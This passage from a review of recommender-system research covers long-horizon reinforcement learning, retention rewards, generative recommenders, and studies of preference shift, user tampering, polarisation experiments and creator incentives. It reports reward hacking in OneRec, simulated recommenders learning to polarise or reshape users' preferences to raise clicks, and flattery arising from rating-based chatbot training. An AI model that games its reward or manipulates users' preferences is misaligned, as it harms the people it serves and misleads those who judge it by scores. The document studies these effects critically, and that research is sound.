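*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tests ranking over a longer horizon. Its method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a slate, the set of items shown together on the screen. The main obstacle is the number of possible slates, since even 20 items make 1,140 different slates of three.

SlateQ avoids learning a value for each slate. It learns the long-term value of each item if the user chooses it, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The value of a slate is then the average of these values, weighted by the chance that the user chooses each item:

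value of slate = Σ P(user chooses item) × long-term value of item

Many recommenders already predict clicks, and those predictions can supply the choice probabilities. The example below uses numbers from Ie and colleagues, with invented titles. The chance that a user chooses an option is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the options, including choosing nothing.

| Option | Appeal | Long-term value if chosen |
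|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Celebrity clip | 2 | 0.8 |
| First documentary | 1 | 1 |
| Second documentary | 1 | 1 |

For a slate with the clip and one documentary, the total appeal is 4. The user chooses the clip half the time and the documentary a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. With both documentaries, the total appeal is 3 and the slate is worth ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.67. The clip makes the user more likely to choose something, but it also draws choices away from the documentary, which is worth more.

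A common shortcut scores each item by appeal times value and picks the items with the highest scores. It would put the clip first, with a score of 1.6 against 1, and miss the best slate. Ie and colleagues show how to find the best slate exactly, but they used the faster shortcut on YouTube.

SlateQ assumes that the user chooses at most one item from each slate, and that only the chosen item affects what happens next. The second assumption is doubtful, as Ie and colleagues acknowledge, because thumbnails may make people curious even if they don't click them.

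In a three-week live test, SlateQ replaced YouTube's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over the following days. Engagement time was statistically significantly higher than with the highly tuned production system. This is better evidence for planning ahead than the earlier YouTube tests, although it again measured success by engagement.

### Rewarding the return visit

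Kuaishou went further and made users' return to the app part of the reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that sets eight weights in the value function each time the app requests videos. The weights apply to predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The weights therefore vary by person and from one request to the next, unlike the single list that X's engineers publish.

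The policy learns to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, added up over future sessions with a discount of 0.95 per session. This signal is hard to learn from:

- People return for reasons unrelated to the app. Cai and colleagues divide the actual gap by a predicted one, so a person expected back in 20 hours who returns after 10 scores 0.5, and one expected in 2 hours who returns after 3 scores 1.5.
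- Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, so heavy and light users get separate policies.
- The signal arrives once per session, hours or days late. Cai and colleagues therefore add an immediate reward, the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. A like counts for as much as one second of watching.

Because of this last addition, a system built for retention still pursues watch time directly.

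In a live test lasting more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often with the system than with a standard method of searching for good weights. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that is about one extra time every six weeks. Daily users rose by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%.

Rewarding short gaps between visits also conflicts with the model by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a quick return mostly reflects impulse and a return after several days mostly reflects value. Kuaishou's policy scores very well when a person closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later out of habit. A later method, *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), assigns the retention reward to the whole sequence of items in a session, which addresses the delay but not the problem of rewarding impulsive returns.

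### Stand-ins for return visits

Another approach is to reward early behaviour that predicts whether users will return, much as the surrogate index uses early outcomes to predict long-term ones in experiments. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for such behaviour at Pinterest, where people save images called pins. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers examined which behaviour on the day between these two periods predicted the change.

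Wang and colleagues' model gave a person who became a regular a higher score than one who did not in 65% to 70% of pairs, which is modestly better than chance. People who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regulars. But once the researchers allowed for the number of pins people had seen, this association turned negative, as did the association for light browsing across many categories. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth were still associated with becoming a regular.

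Pinterest's new rewards give a pin credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that come later in the session, and penalize it for views shorter than a second. Wang and colleagues report that they improved engagement and retention in live tests, and several parts of the site now use the rewards.

The case for the rewards rests partly on two correlations: deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions go with faster return. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. People with a free evening may do all of these things regardless of what Pinterest shows them.

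### Reward models in generative recommenders

Since 2025, much of the work has used reinforcement learning to fine-tune generative recommenders, which output the code that identifies the next item. The first version of Kuaishou's *OneRec* (2025) generated a session of videos and was trained on preferences derived from a reward model. It raised total watch time by 1.68%, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025).

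The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version. The model generates 512 video recommendations for each of a random 1% of users in the training data, and a reward model scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend the videos that scored above average. The reward has three parts.

The first is a "P-Score", which a neural network computes for each person and video. The network trains on clicks, long views, likes and other actions together, with a weight for each. A like can therefore count differently for different people, but the P-Score is still a learned blend of engagement signals, and engineers set the weight for each action.

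The second part rewards valid codes, meaning those that match a real video. Reinforcement learning had made more than half of the model's outputs invalid, and this reward raised the valid share to 95%.

The third part of the reward serves the company's other aims. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from "viral content farms", which recycle other people's clips. Reducing the reward for these videos once they passed a set share cut their exposure by 9.59%, while watch time stayed stable.

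The choice of reward greatly affected the results. When the OneRec team rewarded only the predicted chance of a view, one version raised watch time by 5.9% compared with the old system but cut the number of videos people watched by 13.9%. The team did not consider this feed necessarily better. In another test, a change to the training raised the predicted score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributed this to slight "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The team calls its reward design "very rudimentary".

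In a one-week test, OneRec alone roughly matched Kuaishou's old cascade on time in the app, with about 2% fewer likes. It clearly beat the cascade only when the reward model also picked the best of its outputs to show users.

The source of the reward affects which kind of engagement grows. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training on a reward model's scores favoured likes and other interactions, while training on users' actual responses favoured time in the app.

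These systems use reinforcement learning, but most of them do not plan ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that OneRec's training makes the generator agree with a ranker rather than optimising long-term reward. Their music system plans over a session. It extends the YouTube correction by keeping the importance ratios for several later choices, but they evaluated it only on logged data.

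### Why the gains are small

Two other recent papers report similarly sized gains. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gives the model separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos, and *SWIM* (2026) chooses the best of about 70 candidate lists. The companies define seven-day retention in slightly different ways.

| System | Length of test | Time in the app | Seven-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
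| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | over 100 days | not given | +0.063% |
| OneRec with reward model, Kuaishou | 7 days | +0.54% | +0.05% |
| The same, Kuaishou Lite | 7 days | +1.24% | +0.08% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Kwai Brazil | 7 days | +0.37% | +0.19% |
| *SWIM*, Kuaishou | 7 days | +0.351% | +0.048% |

*SWIM* adds about 25 seconds to the more than two hours a day that Kuaishou's users spend in the app on average. Engineers have tuned the baseline systems for years, which leaves less to gain, and a new method often controls only one stage of the cascade. Much of what brings people back also has nothing to do with ranking.

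Short tests may miss part of the effect. If effects build as slowly as reported for social feeds, a one-week test would show only about 15% of the eventual effect on daily users. Four of the five results in the table come from short tests, although companies often justify these methods by their long-term benefits. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

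### Simulated users

Researchers often use simulators because real experiments are slow, but simulated results can be far too optimistic. Cai and colleagues built a simulator from public logs of short-video viewing, with models that predict how people respond, when they leave and when they return. In the simulator, their method reached 61.8% next-day retention, compared with 58.7% for the weight-search method, a relative gain of about 5%. In the live app, the gain over the same method was about a hundredth as large.

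Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of YouTube's users unworkable. A simulator learns from what people did under the old recommender, so it is least reliable for recommendations that the old system rarely made, and a new policy may favour those. Higher reward-model scores can also fail to increase real engagement. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one training method improved some of these scores but did not significantly increase engagement in a live test.

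Simulators also build in assumptions about what is good for people. In Ie and colleagues' simulator, satisfaction depends entirely on a video's quality, and better videos leave people with more time to keep watching. The longer horizon led SlateQ to recommend better videos because quality lengthens sessions in that simulator. If moreish videos had lengthened sessions instead, the same algorithm would have learned to recommend those.

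### When looking further ahead helps

Optimising over a longer horizon can correct some mistakes. A system that counts only clicks will favour clickbait, even though clickbait reduces later visits. Counting the lost visits as well may prevent this.

A longer horizon can make recommendations worse if the reward is wrong. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, content with a moreishness of 0.8 keeps people for four unwanted items on average. Training a system to maximise session length rewards it for all four, so this favours moreish items more strongly than training it to predict only the response to the current item.

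Predicted survey answers could replace watch time as the reward in either YouTube algorithm, but adding them up over a session can also favor longer sessions with lower-scoring videos. Fourteen videos averaging 0.6 total 8.4, while ten averaging 0.8 total 8. To avoid this, the reward would have to subtract the value of what the person would otherwise have done with the time, which the platform does not observe.

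A system that plans ahead can also increase its reward by changing what people want. In Ie and colleagues' simulator, watching a video shifts the person's interest in its topic, so a recommender can lengthen sessions by steering people towards topics with better videos.

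## Whether recommenders change what users want

People often come to like what they spend time with, so a system that chooses what they see every day probably changes what they want to some degree. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by recommendations. Arguments about preference shifts tend not to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that recommendations influence what people want. A stronger claim is that the system's objective rewards this influence, so the system would score higher if people's preferences changed in a particular way. The strongest is that a deployed system has learned to cause such changes.

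A recommender can change what users want without having an incentive to do so, just as a newspaper with a daily chess column will turn some readers into chess players even if nobody at the paper tracks how many. A recommender that does have an incentive to change users' preferences may still fail to, because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to find a way or has too little control over what people see.

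### An incentive to change people

Suppose a feed can show one person either varied posts or posts that provoke outrage. Varied posts get 0.5 clicks a session. Outrage posts get only 0.4 at first, but after ten sessions the person is more interested in them, and they get 0.8.

| | Clicks, sessions 1 to 10 | Clicks, sessions 11 to 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Outrage posts | 4 | 8 | 12 |

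A system that maximises clicks in the current session shows varied posts every time and collects 10 clicks. A system that plans over all twenty sessions shows outrage posts and collects 12, because those posts change what the user wants.

The system gains from the change only if it plans far enough ahead. Outrage gets 6.4 clicks over 13 sessions and varied posts get 6.5, so the system has to plan over at least 14 sessions. Outrage loses 0.1 clicks in each of the first ten sessions and gains 0.3 in each of the next ten. Each gain comes ten sessions after a loss, so with a discount of γ per session, outrage has the higher total over twenty sessions if 0.3 × γ¹⁰ is more than 0.1, which means γ above about 0.90. Kuaishou's retention system uses 0.95 per session, which is above this threshold, although it optimises return visits instead of clicks. The YouTube system that adds up rewards over 4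 to 10 hours would not count the gain unless the person opened the app more than a dozen times in that period.

### Selection can replace planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making a system short-sighted can fail to remove its incentive to change what users want. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm causes. For a recommender, this includes changes in users' preferences and in who the users are. A news site that shows inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, and its predictions then improve because the readers who stay are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions.

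Krueger and colleagues tested learners on a small game in which each round's reward depends on the learner's current choice and its previous one. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 a round, and always defecting earns −0.5. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners did.

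The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so copying made them more common. Large populations often ended up cooperating even though no learner optimized for reward beyond the current round. One common reinforcement-learning method failed even without an outer loop. With its discount set to zero, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it tended to repeat its choices and so usually cooperated in rounds that already had the extra point.

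Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which people's interest in a topic rises whenever the system puts it first, and people use the service more or less depending on what it shows them. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The design guaranteed some drift, but selection increased it, though only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time.

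A company that tests several recommenders and launches the one with the best numbers runs a similar loop by hand. Suppose it tests two short-sighted systems on the person in the table. One shows a varied feed, and the other, because of a quirk in its training data, shows outrage. In the first ten sessions, the varied feed gets 5 clicks and the outrage feed gets 4. If the company compares the next ten sessions instead, the outrage feed gets 8 clicks and the varied feed gets 5, so the company launches the outrage system. Long tests are better than short ones at catching clickbait, but their results also include clicks from people the system has changed.

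Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the next learner receives any benefit from changes the previous one made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the toy recommender. On a platform, it would mean moving users between the recommenders being tested, but companies normally keep each user in one group to measure long-term effects.

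### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish the incentive to tamper from the learned behaviour. User tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by affecting the user's opinions or interests. They argue that this is true of nearly all recommenders that use reinforcement learning, because what people see affects their interests, which affect what they click later. A system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have taught it to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

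They then built a simulation in which a system recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They assumed, based on experiments on real social media users, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users keener on their own side. For a left-wing user, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out the user's leaning, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked, and the second half showing left-wing posts to the user, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not tamper with the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

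The arithmetic is like that of the outrage feed. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks. If the first ten posts were right-wing instead, they would earn about 1 click. If they were also enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the remaining 20 left-wing posts would earn 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

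The gain from tampering seems to have been small, since a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the source that had performed best did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training converged on tampering every time even though a harmless strategy was nearly as good. But they chose a learning method that provably finds the best strategy given enough training, and methods that work at the scale of a real platform don't have that guarantee.

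### Estimating shifts before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict these changes before they launch a system. Their method has three steps:

- Train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, so that it infers each person's preferences and how they change.
- Simulate the same people using the new recommender, and follow their preferences.
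- Compare the result with "safe" shifts, meaning changes that the designers consider unlikely to be harmful.

They use two safe baselines: people's initial preferences, and the preferences those people would have developed if the feed had shown them random items. The second stands in for having no recommender. A penalised system earns reward for items that score well under both baselines and the person's current preferences. The table gives its results with simulated users.

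| Value of the items chosen, judged by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's tastes to the same place, and the users gained nothing from it when judged by their original tastes. The penalty prevents this but reduces engagement by almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but companies that celebrate gains of a tenth of a percent would be unlikely to agree.

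The researchers also obtained these figures by training and scoring with the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company never has. When they used only a model learned from logs, they overestimated the manipulative system's value under users' starting preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08. The penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one.

All three studies use simulated users, and the researchers set how susceptible those users were to influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations are good evidence that an ordinary objective can reward changing people and that an algorithm can find the strategy, but they provide no evidence about how easily real people change, which determines whether the strategy works.

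### Whose preferences should count

The arithmetic in the outrage example would be the same for someone who finds jazz dull for ten sessions and then loves it, yet most people would call that a good recommendation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that we cannot distinguish such cases by mathematics alone. Someone has to decide whether to judge the outcome by the person's earlier or later preferences.

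Suppose a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 because he has become a believer. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps. There is also a proof, for a simple class of cases, that if changing a person yields a higher long-run average reward than leaving them unchanged, a system with a long enough horizon will always score higher by changing them. A short horizon does not guarantee good recommendations either, because it still rewards clickbait.

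They compare eight objectives, and all of them have flaws.

| Whose preferences judge the recommendations | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| The person's at the start | Locks people into old preferences, and can make them miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on where they would have ended up |
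| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

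Recommenders that use reinforcement learning are closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of its finished replies is closer to the second, which may help explain why such training can produce flattery. The third has a less obvious risk. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

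Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best outcome exists, though they note that people help each other acceptably without one. An experiment can show that a feed changed someone, but their result implies that calling the change harmful requires choosing one of the definitions in the table.

### What happened when X users switched feeds

The best field evidence of influence comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The assignment switched some participants to a different feed and left others on the one they already used. The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying, in percentage points.

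| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, while switching it off had none. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It did not change party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

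The results for switching the algorithm on come from only 1,206 people, because three-quarters of participants already used it. The result for followed accounts comes from 556 people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect outlasts the algorithm because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed ended up with about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, on X or in Meta's 2020 experiments, whose participants had already used Meta's algorithm for years. The explanation is plausible,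 but the researchers did not survey anyone again later, so they are inferring that the effect lasts.

New follows are the study's closest measure of a preference shift, since they change what a person has asked to see. The study does not show that X's objective rewarded the shift. The algorithm favoured conservative posts and political activists and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. A system that only predicted immediate reactions could make the same choices if those posts drew more reactions, and people's opinions could then change as a side effect.

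However, changing how content is ranked can change affective polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, in a large field experiment and found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and time spent.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Critics of YouTube say, more specifically, that its recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme videos and so to more extreme opinions. Many early studies of this followed chains of recommendations from a starting video. *Systematic review*, a survey of that work, points out that most of them ignored personalisation.

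Later audits gave automated accounts a viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, accounts trained on very left-wing videos got recommendations with an average slant of −0.75 on a scale from −1 to +1, which moved to −0.79 as the accounts followed the recommendations. For very right-wing accounts, the average went from +0.77 to +0.79. Both groups got recommendations that strongly matched their slant from the start, and these hardly became more extreme.

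In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's effect on what people watch from the viewer's own choices. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then continued with what the person actually watched next, while the other three used simple rules to pick from YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the one that followed the person, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on the homepage longer.

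This is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers further at the time of the study, which used viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about the system before YouTube changed it in 2019. Because the study used bots, it also could not measure changes in opinion. The method treats whatever the real person went on to watch as their own preference, even if years of earlier recommendations helped to form it.

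In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos and chose each next one from four suggestions. Some participants got a balanced mix of suggestions, and others got three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't.

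The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives' choices were 12 percentage points less liberal, about the change expected if they had picked at random from what the system offered. The experiments could detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with two small exceptions they found none. In the fourth experiment, a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than a sequence of constant extremity.

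The usual objection is that people watched for only 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues reply that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds, and many of those found effects. Their own measure also detected a small effect of which video moderates saw first. These points are evidence against quick radicalisation but not against slow change. In the outrage example, 23 minutes would fall within the first ten sessions, before the person has changed and while outrage still loses clicks. Effects on viewing are easier to produce than effects on opinion. In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), combining personalisation with a reward for engagement increased consumption of ideologically extreme items.

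### Testing whether a deployed system has learned to change people

None of this field evidence shows that a deployed system has learned to change people's preferences to score better on its objective. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, showing that would require comparing the system with one trained as if people could not change.

A company could compare a far-sighted and a short-sighted recommender in two stages. It would first train both on the same data and randomly assign users to one or the other for several months. It would then give both groups an identical feed for a few weeks, as Google did with advertisements. If the groups still clicked on different things, the two systems had changed people differently. The company could also ask both groups at the start and at the end what they wanted from their feed, which would show whether they had moved towards or away from their own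 earlier wishes.

That would establish influence, and the second stage would test the reason for it. Far-sighted systems also give up immediate clicks for innocent reasons, such as exploring a person's tastes or avoiding clickbait. The company would retrain the far-sighted system without the reward for changing people, for example by scoring later recommendations against a model of each user's starting preferences. If the retrained system stopped making the unpopular early recommendations, the original system had probably made them because changing people was rewarded. The test would depend on the quality of the model of starting preferences, and the company could mistake a system's response to a natural change in someone's interests for tampering.

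Outsiders can test a recommender's influence on users with experiments like the one on X, and they can look for incentives to influence users where a company publishes its objective. Retraining the system requires access to the company's training process. YouTube and Kuaishou have published live tests of their far-sighted recommenders, but these measured engagement while each test group was still using its own system. The gains could have come from matching people better or from making them easier to please.

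## How creators respond to what the ranking rewards

Recommendations influence what creators make as well as what people watch. Creators see which of their posts spread and make more like them, so the current ranking affects which posts are available to recommend later. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to quality in past data but become a poor one once a feed ranks by it.

Suppose each creator can put up to 10 units of effort into a post. A point of quality takes 2 units, a point of clickbait takes 1, and a point of either adds one point of engagement. Before feeds rank by engagement, every creator adds 2 points of clickbait out of habit and 0 to 4 points of quality, depending on how hard they work. In data from this period, posts differ in engagement only because they differ in quality, so an analyst would conclude that engagement measures quality perfectly.

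The platform then ranks by engagement. Clickbait adds twice as much engagement per unit of effort as quality does, so creators who want an audience make posts with 10 points of clickbait and no quality. These posts get more engagement than any earlier post, but engagement no longer indicates quality.

If the platform could score quality and clickbait separately, with weights w_q and w_c, a unit of effort would earn w_q/2 when spent on quality and w_c when spent on clickbait. Creators would put all their effort into clickbait until w_q was more than twice w_c, and then all of it into quality. Weighting quality 50% more than clickbait would therefore still leave all the effort on clickbait.

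### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and so charges a high interest rate, it makes the default more likely. Performativity is broader than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, a performative prediction can also make itself come true.

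Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that appear after somebody deploys a model θ, and define

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

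These can be different models, as an adaptation of their example shows. Suppose a system predicts how often people finish videos in a popular genre and a niche one. Before launch, people finish 70% of videos in the popular genre and 30% in the niche one. After launch, creators put more work into the genre that the system favours. For each point by which the system's prediction for the popular genre exceeds 50%, that genre's true finish rate rises by 0.2 points and the niche genre's falls by 0.2 points.

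| Model | Predicted rate, popular genre | True rate after launch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the system from 70% to 74% and then towards 75%, where it stays. The optimal model exaggerates the finish rate by nearly 7 points but still has the lowest error, because the exaggeration pushes creators further and makes viewers' behaviour easier to predict.

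Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The effort example violates the second condition, because a tiny change in the weights can move all of a creator's effort from clickbait to quality. A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk, which is the expected error on the data that results from using the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains how a model can look accurate on data it has shaped without being valuable.

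Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommender learned from the new data to serve that content.

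### Games between creators

Game theorists model creators' choices directly. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator gains by moving alone.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) show that users can lose out even when the platform knows exactly what satisfies them. The table uses the scores from their example, with invented names. One creator chooses between a football report and a card trick, while a rival always makes a cookery lesson. The platform shows each user the video that satisfies them most, and creators want as many views as possible.

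| Satisfaction | Maya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Card trick | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rival's cookery lesson | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The football report would win only Lena, and total satisfaction would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. The card trick would narrowly win Tom, and also Lena, who has nothing better to watch. The creator therefore makes the card trick, and total satisfaction is 2.0 instead of 2.6.

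Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no system can always show something, meet their definition of fairness to creators (which includes showing the most satisfying item most often), and also guarantee an equilibrium in which creators need not randomise. Their alternative, the Shapley mediator, draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose satisfaction score is at least that high. If none qualifies, it shows nothing. Under this rule, the football report earns 1.6 expected views and the card trick 0.7, so the creator makes the football report. Total satisfaction is 2.145, a modest gain, because the system shows nothing about 13% of the time and does not always pick the best match.

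Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, ask when creators specialise. In their model, each creator makes one item, chooses how well it suits each kind of taste, and earns the number of users who see it minus the cost of making it. Cost is the item's overall magnitude raised to a power β. If two users have no tastes in common, an item that suits one of them at level q costs q^β, and an item that suits both at that level costs 2^(β/2) × q^β. The broad item reaches twice as many people, so it is worth making only if 2^(β/2) is at most 2, or β is at most 2. Above that, creators specialise. Specialists compete less directly and can make a profit, whereas profits are zero when everyone makes the same genre. The model leaves out clickbait, so any effort a creator makes in it benefits some user.

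*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) adds clickbait and readers who skip any post worth less to them than their alternative. In the effort example, suppose a post is worth to these readers its quality, minus its clickbait, plus 1. Nobody would read a post with 10 points of clickbait and no quality, so the creator needs some quality to keep readers.

| Ranking | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Worth to the reader |
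|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| By quality | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random ranking, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make none, and the reader still gets a plain post worth 1. Engagement ranking leads creators to add clickbait until the post is barely worth reading. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all readers are alike and value an effortless post, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random ranking. If an effortless post is worth nothing or less to them, they get zero under both rankings. With two kinds of reader who differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either ranking can be better.

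In Immorlica and colleagues' model, higher-quality posts also contain more clickbait, because quality gives a creator room to add clickbait without losing readers. In their example, a creator with 16 units of effort would make 5 points of quality and 6 of clickbait. They checked this against tweet ratings collected by Milli and colleagues, and found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed. This is weak support because it uses likes to measure quality, and likes are themselves a form of engagement.

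Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when readers vary widely in their tolerance for clickbait, because each creator then aims at one narrow group and puts little effort into quality. The proof assumes only two creators and clickbait that takes no effort to make. When readers are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

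These results assume that readers can judge a post before reading it. Real clickbait works by misleading readers, so they could end up worse off than if they hadn't read it.

A platform with little data on a user usually pulls its estimate of their tastes towards a default, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a fixed catalogue, the bias leads to some poor matches. According to *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), it also distorts what creators make, because they move towards the platform's estimate of the user. Platforms should therefore accept noisier, less biased estimates than they would with a fixed catalogue.

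### What publishers and pages did

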